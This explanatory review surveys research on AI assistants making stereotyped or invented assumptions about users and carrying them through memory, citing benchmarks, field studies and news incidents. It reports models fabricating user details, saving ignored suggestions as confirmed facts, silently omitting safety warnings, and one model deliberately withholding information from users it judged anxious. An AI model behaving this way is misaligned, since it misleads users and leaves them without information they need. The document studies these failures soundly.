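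Facebook posts are weak evidence of personality, so even a good predictor that relied on them would stay near the average. The researchers therefore ran a second test, giving the models each user's actual personality scores and no posts. Even then, the three small models often drifted towards typical answers for people with very high or very low scores. GPT-4 followed the scores well at both extremes, most clearly for two of the five traits, extraversion and neuroticism. Of the tests in this group of studies, this one comes closest to meeting all three conditions for stereotyping. Di Cursi and colleagues note that newer models may do better.

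Models make similar errors when they know both a person's group and an opinion of theirs that is unusual for that group. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards such personas than towards those whose opinion matched their group. The personas were imaginary, but the models were told their opinions, which contradicted the stereotype.

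Real facts about a person may even move a model's answers closer to what is typical of the person's group. When Zhong and colleagues added a few of the respondent's own values to the demographic profile, such as scepticism about government, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Evidence about an individual should usually move a good predictor's answers away from the centre of the group and towards the person. GPT-5.1 may have used the values as further hints about the group, since many values are more common in some groups than in others. This explanation is a guess, because the test covered only one model and did not measure accuracy.

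### Claims that nothing the user said supports

Assistants write letters and recommendations more often than they answer surveys. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces *MirageBench*, which tests how much assistants invent about the user in this kind of writing. It has 150 imaginary users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The assistant sees only three facts about a user, for example that the user is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel. It then responds to six requests, such as suggesting a birthday gift or describing the user's home.

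Claude Opus 4.7 extracted every claim about the user from the answers of 12 other models. It sorted the 143,616 claims into four categories. *Grounded* claims restate the three facts, and *reasonable* claims go one common-sense step beyond them. *Stereotyped* claims rely on what is common in a group, and *fabricated* claims have no basis. Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as over-inference. A person sorted 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels and chose the same category as Claude for 90% of them. The two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time.

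On average, 10.5% of a model's claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were fabrications, for a total over-inference rate of 41.6%. The total ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3 8B, and it also depended heavily on the request.

| Request | Stereotyped (%) | Fabricated (%) | Over-inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
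| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

Some of these requests require the assistant to invent details. One asks what the assistant *thinks* the user's home looks like, which can't be known from a job, a hobby and a cat. A convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that the user has not mentioned. The instructions also told the models to be "specific and personalized". The claim that a user is planning a weekend trip counts as fabricated even when the user has just asked for an itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that the rate is therefore an upper limit for requests that presuppose such facts.

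The gift request is a fairer test, because a model can base its suggestion on the hobbies the user mentioned. Even there, 27% of the claims went beyond what the facts supported. An assistant could also have asked a question first or labelled its guesses. The 41.6% figure is best read as the rate at which models fill gaps when pushed, which is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

Models' self-assessments are a poor guide to which models over-infer the most. When asked to sort the claims in its own answers, Qwen3 8B classed only 13% as over-inference, the lowest rate among the 12 models, although Claude gave it the highest. The self-assessed rates and Claude's had a rank correlation of −0.60, but with so few models the true correlation could be close to zero. Self-assessment was more useful for comparing answers from the same model, and for most models it identified fairly well which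 answers contained the most over-inference. In a small follow-up with eight rounds of conversation, unsupported claims also accumulated in most models' notes about the user.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

A third of the users in MirageBench are stereotypical, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third are counter-stereotypical and the rest are neutral. Over-inference made up 37.0% of the claims about counter-stereotypical users, compared with 44.8% for stereotypical users and 43.9% for neutral ones. All 12 models over-inferred less about counter-stereotypical users than about stereotypical ones. Stereotyped claims were less common for counter-stereotypical users than for stereotypical ones (7.6% compared with 12.7%), as were fabricated claims (29.4% compared with 32.1%).

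The lower rate does not mean that models understood these users better. A claim counts as over-inference only if the three facts don't support it, whether or not it is true. The profile of the software engineer with the cat says that he reads science fiction, so a model that guessed this from his job would be making an unsupported but true claim. Derek teaches kindergarten, has just knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and can deadlift 500 pounds. His profile says that he listens to death metal and classical piano, so a guess that he likes gentle folk songs would be both unsupported and false.

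An assistant can therefore make fewer stereotyped claims about a group and still make more false ones. If stereotyped guesses were right 60% of the time for stereotypical users but only 20% of the time for counter-stereotypical users, false stereotypes would make up 5.1% of the claims about stereotypical users (0.4 × 12.7%) and 6.1% of those about counter-stereotypical users (0.8 × 7.6%). These accuracy figures are invented, but stereotyped guesses are probably less accurate for counter-stereotypical users, because the researchers gave those users attributes that defy expectations.

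The facts themselves may also explain part of the lower rate. A 500-pound deadlift and a hand-knitted scarf are more distinctive than a job and a common hobby, so a model can use them instead of inventing details. An unusual combination may also make a model less likely to guess. The three groups revealed different facts, so the benchmark cannot separate these effects.

The data needed to compare the number of false claims about each group apparently exist, because Claude also used each user's full profile to mark claims as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to verify. But Sun and colleagues do not report how often the claims contradicted the profiles in each group. Their only error rates come from a separate test in which models listed what they could infer from the three facts. Between 0.7% and 4.6% of those inferences were incorrect, depending on the model, and these figures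 are not broken down by group either. MirageBench thus establishes that models make many unsupported claims about their users, but not that they make more false claims about atypical users.

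## Tests of whether wrong assumptions persist in memory

A wrong guess in a letter of recommendation affects only that letter, but one that an assistant saves to memory can affect every later conversation, including ones about unrelated subjects.

### How a guess becomes a lasting error

A guess becomes a lasting error only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation, applies it to an answer, and fails to revise it when the user gives contrary evidence. For example, Derek, the kindergarten teacher in MirageBench, listens to death metal. An assistant that guesses he likes gentle folk songs will keep recommending them only if it saves the guess, retrieves it when he asks for a playlist, builds the playlist around it, and keeps it after he mentions a death metal concert. Most studies test one or two of these steps, and apparently none has followed a single stereotyped guess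 through all four.

Saving a guess as a fact can make it harder to correct later. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory, which holds fragments of what the user said, from inference, which produces conclusions the user never stated. An assistant that saves both as plain notes loses track of how uncertain its conclusions were. Suppose it is 60% sure that Derek likes folk songs, and he then makes a remark that someone who doesn't like them would be eight times as likely to make. An ideal reasoner would lower the probability to 16%. If the assistant has saved the guess as a fact and now treats it as 99% certain, the same remark lowers the probability only to 93%.

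### Writing

Sun and colleagues tested the first step, and part of the last, in a pilot with two imaginary users. Each of the 12 models from their main test started with three facts about a user and received a new message in each of eight rounds. After each message, the model updated a profile with fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The table shows the number of inferred traits in the profiles of seven models, averaged over the two users.

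| Model | Inferred traits after round 1 | After round 8 | Removed per round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6 |

The five models that accumulated traits fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of them per round. If every trait is equally likely to be removed, one from the first round has a 70% to 97% chance of remaining in the eighth. However, the models were prompted not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them", so some of the growth comes from following that instruction. The counts also include correct inferences.

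The prompt allowed models to remove what a user had contradicted, but Sun and colleagues found no case of a model doing so. When models did remove text, they appeared to be rewording or reorganizing it. In one example, GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7. The user could have been to big cities for work, so the contradiction is not quite direct. A model that followed the prompt literally might keep the note, but a careful one would at least mark it as doubtful.

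An assistant's own suggestions can enter memory too. In one scenario from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), an assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on to something else. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind, set in histories of 18 sessions, and tested four models with four memory systems. No combination got both versions right in more than 23% of pairs. An ignored suggestion made the models 9 to 38 percentage points more likely to take the action than if the assistant had never suggested it.

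Chen and colleagues also examined the notes of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents kept a suggestion that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Turning memory on made them 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored suggestion. Opportunities for such errors are common. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, users did not respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

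The study shows an assistant making assumptions and acting on them, but users only ignored its suggestions and did not contradict them, and the suggestions had nothing to do with stereotypes. Still, an assistant could come to treat a stereotype as a user's preference in the same way. For example, if it suggests gentle exercise to a 70-year-old runner because of her age and she doesn't respond, it may later treat gentle exercise as her own choice.

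Models can also turn a passing remark into a general trait. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) simulated users who mentioned, while organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. When five models wrote notes for future conversations, they recorded the remark in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna's note included the advice to "use gentle, reassuring language". The user had supplied the information, but the note left out that it came from one remark in a conversation about something else.

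### Retrieving

A correction in memory helps only if the software retrieves it. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors through memory systems, describes a user whose stored notes included an old count of 27 bird species and a later count of 32. The search returned the old count but not the later one. Such a search selects notes that are close in meaning to the question, and an outdated note can be as close as a current one.

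How often retrieval causes errors depends on the system. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it accounted for 55% of errors with the A-Mem system but none with LangMem. In 46% of LangMem's errors, the system had lost the necessary information while writing its notes. When the model received the whole history instead of notes, 71% of its errors occurred even though the evidence was available. Better retrieval would therefore help users of some systems, but many errors arise after the model has received the right information.

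### Applying

Cahyono's main test examines what assistants leave out because of a note about the user. It uses 100 everyday questions that require care to answer safely. In one, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer needs a warning about carbon monoxide. The assistant's memory always contains the facts that create the risk, and in some versions it also contains a preference or trait of the user's.

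Two other models judged the answers. An answer counts as missing critical information if both judges find at least one critical point absent, and the omission is silent if neither judge sees any sign in the answer that the assistant left something out. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed critical information, with the percentage of silent omissions in brackets.

| Model | Facts only | Note that the user prefers short, simple answers | The model's own notes after the remark about anxiety and numbers |
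|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 (14) | 64 (59) | 29 (24) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 (6) | 23 (17) | 14 (11) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 (7) | 27 (22) | 16 (12) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 (3) | 12 (10) | 7 (6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 (4) | 14 (13) | 9 (8) |

A stated preference for short answers increased omissions in every model. Such a user asked for some loss of detail, but short answers can still include warnings. Most of the increase came from length. Answers written with a preference or trait in memory missed something critical 14 percentage points more often than answers written without one, but only 3 points more often when Cahyono compared answers of equal length.

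The inferred trait had less effect than the table suggests, because any earlier chat can make answers worse. Gemini missed something critical in 29% of answers after the chat with the remark, and in 27% after the same chat without it. The remark made a clear difference only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points. This may be because DeepSeek deliberately left out information. When the memory described a user as anxious and bad with numbers, DeepSeek decided to do so because of the user in 78% of its written reasoning traces.

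Notes about the user's background had much less effect. Cahyono added a line saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini and second-language speakers, and most of the others were too small to distinguish from chance. By contrast, the long autobiographies made Claude Opus less accurate for less educated users. A plain line in memory may evoke a stereotype less strongly than a caricatured autobiography does, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

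These omissions may not change what people do. In one test, GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer. With the facts alone, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, compared with 22% with the stated preference, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-6 Luna could fill many gaps from its own knowledge, and someone asking where to put a generator may not be able to.

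A correct note can also lead to a bad answer if the assistant applies it in the wrong situation. *PairPref*, by Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same, but only one situation calls for using the preference. In one example, a user who accepts only single-origin coffee brewed by hand asks what to drink at a market. In one situation, the user can afford anything at the counter. In the other, the credit on the user's wristband covers only coffee from a self-serve urn.

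When eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. They did better when choosing from four prepared replies, with success rates of 23.6% to 66.4%, so they could often recognize a suitable answer even when they didn't write one. With a stricter prompt, the five models that completed the test still used the preference in both situations in 54.0% to 85.5% of pairs.

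Some of these failures are debatable. Claude Opus 5 told the coffee drinker to "skip the urn" and visit another shop later, which might suit someone who drinks only one kind of coffee. The scoring counted implicit reliance on a preference as use, and it excluded answers that offered one option with the preference and one without, though some users would welcome such answers. In a clearer example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an assistant recommended a model called Atlas for summarizing a financial report because the user generally preferred it, while acknowledging that a rival had better figures for the task.

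The preferences in PairPref are true, so the results are not direct evidence about stereotypes. But they suggest that when a note reaches the model, it will probably affect the answer even if the situation gives the model reason not to use it. A false note may well have the same influence.

### Revising

*HorizonBench*, by Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can tell that a preference has changed when the user mentions only the event that changed it. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. Later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model chooses among five replies that suit different preferences, and one of the wrong replies suits her old preference.

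The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 25 models, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

Outdated preferences explain only a small part of this difficulty. Of the wrong answers, 29.2% matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. All 25 models showed both patterns, but they also did badly when nothing had changed. The old preference had a larger effect in a separate set of questions with shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. There,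 47.7% of wrong answers matched the old preference, and the accuracy gap was 5.7 points.

The November 2026 version of the paper includes a follow-up with newer models. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations relevant to the preference. The models answered 27.0% and 58.0% correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points, though many errors remained. The models' main problem was therefore inferring the change from the evidence rather than finding the evidence.

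Memory software did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with notes from a system called Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. People who describe a new job rarely mention how they like to discuss philosophy, so the wording usually doesn't connect the two.

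An assistant should not drop a preference after every major event, though, because the old preference is usually still the best guess. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of 470 planned events came with a large shift in two to five of the six preferences that the person had linked to the event. However, HorizonBench usually gives models more evidence than the event alone, because the new preference appears more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories that the researchers checked.

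Models can also fail when the change is stated outright. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) first tested this by asking models for the latest value of a variable after a text had changed it repeatedly. Qwen2.5 7B was nearly perfect on equally long texts without changes, but it made 333 errors on texts with changes, and 331 of those were old values of the right variable. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 54 models. When earlier values could be confused with the right one, 56.1% of errors were another value from the correct category.

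Guo and colleagues found that in dialogues about meals, music and learning styles, models often retained a user's new preference but answered with an old one. Even when the answer was outdated, a probe trained on the models' internal activity gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and 82.2% in a Llama model. Mentioning the old preference closer to the question, even when clearly marked as historical, raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. This could matter to people who correct an assistant, since they often have to name the assumption they are rejecting. GPT-4o did not give any outdated answers.

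The same study suggests that HorizonBench may understate how often models fall back on old preferences, because it uses only multiple-choice questions. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or chose from a list. But an old preference accounted for 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list.

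Newer models are much better at tracking simple changes. After 256 changes to one value, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Frontier models still failed on most questions about long operational logs in which each of 2,048 steps depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered nine of 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Few conversations about a user's tastes are that complicated, so a current model that has the user's correction in its context will probably get the simple cases right.

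### Outdated notes and notes that were never true

Tests of revision mostly concern outdated information, which was once true, whereas a stereotyped assumption was never true of the person. *Before Bringing It Up*, a 2026 interview study on AI companions' memory, includes examples of both. In one participant's role-play, two years had passed and the character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. Because another participant had often confided in it, the AI wrongly inferred that he wanted it to listen rather than give guidance. A third described being treated as "introverted" in every situation despite sometimes being outgoing, and said that explicit corrections could help.

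Outdated notes and stereotyped notes require different evidence. An outdated note usually comes from something the user said, so a newer statement can replace it. A stereotyped note may not come from anything the user said, and no later event made it false. The user may even have contradicted it before the assistant wrote it down. An assistant that always trusts the latest statement will correct many outdated notes but keep false assumptions about anything the user has never mentioned.

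*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) comes closer to testing notes that were never true, because it plants errors in a model's memory and follows them through later rounds. Errors about preferences lasted longest in Qwen2.5 7B, and errors about plans in OLMo 3 7B. Errors about the user's profile generally faded sooner or fluctuated more. An error could persist because the model kept it when updating its notes, or because the error changed the questions that followed, as in Grundy. The comparison is between kinds of notes, such as plans and routines, so it doesn't show whether an error that fits a stereotype lasts longer than one that doesn't.

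### Whether errors last longer for atypical users

Apparently no study shows that wrong assumptions last longer for atypical users than for others. MirageBench includes counter-stereotypical users, but its memory pilot followed only two users and did not compare groups. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied social bias over 100 turns, but the bias was about people other than the user. Simulated users slipped prejudiced remarks into ordinary questions, and the models' later judgements of other people, such as salary estimates, became more biased.

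*The Personalization Trap*, by Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), compares groups of users but does not measure how long errors last. It gave 15 models a stored profile of an advantaged or disadvantaged user, then asked them to identify emotions in short scenarios about other people, where the profile should make no difference. Six models were significantly less accurate with disadvantaged profiles, and one was more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones, so adding any profile lowered its accuracy much more than switching from an advantaged profile to a disadvantaged one. Disadvantaged users are not necessarily atypical, and the profiles contained no false assumptions for the models to correct.

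Memory could harm atypical users more even if false notes lasted no longer than true ones. Suppose an assistant saves the same guess about 100 users, and it is true of 90 of them. If the assistant removes 2% of its notes at each update, regardless of what users say, 87% remain after seven updates. The remaining notes do not harm the 90 typical users, but about nine of the ten atypical users still have a false note. To find out whether false notes also last longer, researchers could give matched users the same note, make it true for only half of them, and have all of them mention relevant facts equally often. They would then count how many conversations pass before the note stops affecting the answers.

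## Observations of deployed assistants and reported incidents

Researchers decide what the model knows about its user in a laboratory study, but in a real account that information comes from months of chats, settings and saved notes that outsiders normally can't see. To study real accounts, researchers have people question their own assistants or donate their account records. News reports add individual cases, which show that an error can happen but not how often it does.

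### A field study of 800 accounts

In a 2025 field study, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, each group split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants turned personalization on, pasted 13 questions into their own accounts, each in a new chat, and sent back the answers. Nine of the questions were requests for recommendations, such as films, haircuts, credit cards or neighbourhoods. Two were about science, and two called for moral judgements. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

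The researchers compared two groups by counting how often each group got each answer and measuring how far apart the two sets of counts were. They then shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. Most of the 22 comparisons by race and gender that they had registered in advance showed no significant difference. Film recommendations, for example, hardly varied.

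The clearest exceptions concerned gender. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, which few people would call an error. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards it suggested to women had slightly lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly lower incomes. American law prohibits advertisers of housing and credit from discriminating by gender, but it is unclear whether the same rules apply to a chatbot's suggestions.

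### Stated identities and real accounts

Wang and colleagues also queried the same two models as simulated users who stated their race or gender. When the prompt included "keep in mind that I am Black", a phrase from the audit by Kantharuban and colleagues, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* 100% of the time. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended that film to one of the 400 participants, 200 of whom were Black. Simulated women always got *Little Women*, and simulated men never did. Simulated users who gave only a name, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller, also got more divergent answers than real users.

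Chance cannot explain this gap. If at most one of 200 Black users got *Black Panther*, the true rate for such users is very likely below 3%. But the two results are compatible, because an audit measures how much an identity changes the answer when the model has clear information about it. Across real accounts, the average effect also depends on how often the model has and uses that information:

average effect ≈ share of accounts where the model uses the identity × effect in those accounts

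For *Black Panther*, the second factor may be close to 100 percentage points, while the first seems to have been close to zero. Participants asked each question in a new chat, and 40% of the ChatGPT accounts contained no saved notes, so the model often had little information about the user. The simulated requests were also unusual because they included the phrase "keep in mind", which encourages the model to use the information. Simulated users who said they were White got *Black Panther* 6% of the time, far more often than real users did, so mentioning race at all probably makes the film more likely.

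The audits are therefore still good evidence about users who state their identity in a request. A user who mentions being autistic while asking about a party is in much the same position as the simulated users in the autism audit. But the audits greatly overstate how much race and gender affect the answers given to users who don't mention either, at least for the questions and models in the field study.

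The field study could have missed smaller effects. Each person got one answer to each question, and a shift of a few percentage points in one recommendation could easily go unnoticed among the others. The study also left out Asian, Hispanic, Indigenous and non-binary people, and more than half of the participants were between 25 and 44.

### Errors that group averages hide

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally but fails everyone who wants something else. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to nearly everyone, but Chinese food to only three of 387 people. Chinese food is common in America, so the default does not simply reflect what Americans eat.

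ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to suggest dating apps meant for a user's group, and ChatGPT also suggested one such app to people outside its intended group. ChatGPT suggested an app for queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users, and Gemini did so for only 8 of 72. ChatGPT suggested BLK, an app for Black people, to 6 of 189 Black users. It also suggested Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, almost none of whom were queer men.

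These figures give little sign that ChatGPT had inferred anyone's sexual orientation, because its suggestions had little to do with orientation. Only 14 queer users got any queer app, so at least 46 of the 60 people who got Grindr did not identify as queer. Those 46 were about 15% of the ChatGPT users who did not identify as queer, and 18% of its queer users got a queer app. The underlying model did not suggest Grindr outside users' accounts, but the developer's instructions to ChatGPT could explain that difference as well as anything in the accounts.

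Many answers therefore fitted people badly. But the study has no record of what participants had told their chatbots, so it cannot show that the chatbots ignored evidence.

### Changes to memory since the field study

A current account may give the model much more information about the user. Four in five of the ChatGPT participants used the free version, and ChatGPT at the time personalized its answers mainly from saved notes. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving notes during conversations in April 2024. In April 2025, it also began to draw on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version relies on this process to combine many conversations into one picture of the user, which it updates over time. For example, a note about a trip to Singapore in July changes to the past tense once the trip is over.

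The new system also lets users read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, see which information it used to personalize an answer.

More information could help ChatGPT learn that atypical users differ from the default, but it could also give the model more cues to misread. OpenAI evaluates the system on whether it retains useful facts, follows preferences and stays current. These evaluations don't directly test whether it infers things the user never stated. Apparently nobody has repeated the field study since the change, so the small differences it found may not apply to ChatGPT today.

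### What ChatGPT wrote down about real users

The notes an assistant saves about a user are better evidence of what it assumes than its recommendations are. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT records of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested and donated their data. The records of 65 of them contained saved notes, 2,050 in total.

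ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes without a request from the user to remember, save or forget something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 notes from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both studies identified requests mainly by searching for certain words and phrases, so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently.

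Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history, while 47% appeared in the message that triggered the note. They report the first figure as the share of notes directly grounded in what users had said, but a note can reuse a user's words and still misrepresent their meaning. The history also included earlier notes, so a note that repeated an old mistake would count as grounded.

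A second, more informative measure used GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 ratings and mostly agreed with them. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the notes rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

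By this measure, about 9% of the notes had little or no support, compared with 41.6% of the claims in MirageBench. The comparison is rough, because MirageBench pushed models to write something personal from very few facts, while ChatGPT could choose what to save and usually saved something the user had just said. The MirageBench rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a real assistant's memory is invented. Still, 9% is about three doubtful notes for each person who had any, and each could affect many later answers.

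The field study's averages also hide extreme cases. One participant reported that nothing in ChatGPT's notes was true, including the name, age and job. The study includes no explanation of how this happened.

Neither study of notes counted stereotypes. The guess about Nirvana, for instance, was based on the person's own request, not on a group they belonged to. OpenAI's rules at the time barred ChatGPT from saving sensitive details such as race or health unless the user asked, which may help explain why race had so little effect in the field study. ChatGPT did not follow these rules consistently. Of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined, 7% contained especially sensitive information, most often about health.

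A well-grounded note can still misrepresent the user. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which ChatGPT recorded a question about a passing symptom as a lasting trait, such as a "persistent dry cough". They altered the examples to protect people's privacy and did not measure how common such notes were. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT recorded desires much more often than passing emotions. They interpret this as a sign that it tends to record lasting information, but a desire that looks lasting in a note may have been a single request.

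### Names and dialects

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Singha, an Indian job applicant, had asked ChatGPT to proofread the English in his application. According to DW, the corrected version gave him a surname that signals a higher caste. His application did not mention his surname, and according to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT apparently took the "s" in his email address to stand for Sharma. Singha grew up in West Bengal in a neighbourhood of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and was the first in his family to graduate from college. In an extract of the article on The Living Library, he objects that ChatGPT reaffirms who is fit to write an academic cover letter by considering "what is most likely or most probable".

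ChatGPT assumed a surname and added it to the application, but it is unclear whether it had evidence against that assumption, because an "s" fits Sharma as well as Singha. A single answer also cannot establish why it chose Sharma. The model may have associated academics with higher-caste names, as Singha's objection suggests, or it may have picked a common surname that begins with S for reasons unrelated to caste. Someone could test this by submitting the same letter many times, changing only the job, and comparing the surnames that ChatGPT supplies.

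*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) compares chatbots and reports that Grok was more likely to keep a person's surname and Dalit identity, while others tended to drop them. Surnames also affected stories about successful entrepreneurs. Gemini described Sunita Kamble as a Dalit woman who founded a sustainable packaging company, but when the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of an AI health company with venture capital funding. These stories are about third parties, so they show an association with caste but not how Gemini treats a user called Kamble.

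DW also describes research in which Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave vague or incorrect answers to people who wrote in African American English. Typing errors could make the answers worse. The cause may be poorer comprehension of the dialect rather than an assumption about the person. The customer gets a worse answer either way, but better comprehension would not correct a stereotyped assumption.

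### A chatbot's account of its own motives

TechCrunch's *No, you can't get your AI to 'admit' to being sexist* describes a 2025 exchange between Perplexity, an AI search assistant, and a Black woman developer called Cookie. She suspected it was ignoring her instructions, so she changed her profile picture to a White man and asked whether it was ignoring them because she was a woman. According to chat logs that TechCrunch saw, the assistant replied that it did not think a woman could "possibly understand quantum algorithms" and several other subjects well enough to have produced her work. The company told TechCrunch that it could not verify the exchange and that several markers indicated the queries were not from Perplexity.

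Even if the logs are authentic, they are weak evidence that her gender caused the problem. Her question was leading, and according to KnowTechie's summary, experts quoted in the article warned that models may generate the answer a user seems to want. Changing the picture did little to improve the test because her question still identified her as a woman.

Chatbots are unreliable even about simpler matters, such as whether they know a user's name. In the field study, 251 people who had put their names in ChatGPT's settings asked it for their names, and it told 39% of them that it didn't know. It also gave names to 36 people who had not supplied one, and 15 of those names were wrong. Kantharuban and colleagues likewise found that models denied using a user's race while their recommendations leaned towards it. A chatbot's confession of sexism is no more trustworthy than these denials. To find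 out whether gender mattered, someone would have to submit the same work many times from accounts that differ only in the user's gender, then compare how well the assistant follows the instructions.

### Adults whom ChatGPT treats as minors

The best-documented way an assistant can override what users say about themselves is ChatGPT's age prediction, a deliberate feature. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) that a separate model would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the model predicts that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and advice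 that promotes unhealthy dieting.

According to the help page, this can happen even to people who have already given an adult date of birth. When the prediction is wrong, their case meets all three conditions: the system assumes that the user is a minor because of patterns common among minors, has been told otherwise, and imposes the restrictions anyway. The consequences have grown since January. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI now places users it identifies as under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

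TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers have been placed under these restrictions, but gives no error rate. OpenAI's help page acknowledges only that the system "is not perfect". TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers could all contribute. If so, the errors fall mainly on adults whose habits are unusual for their age.

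OpenAI introduced age prediction after lawsuits alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. OpenAI writes in *Building towards age prediction* that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. The company called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. When the system is unsure of someone's age, OpenAI applies the restrictions for teenagers.

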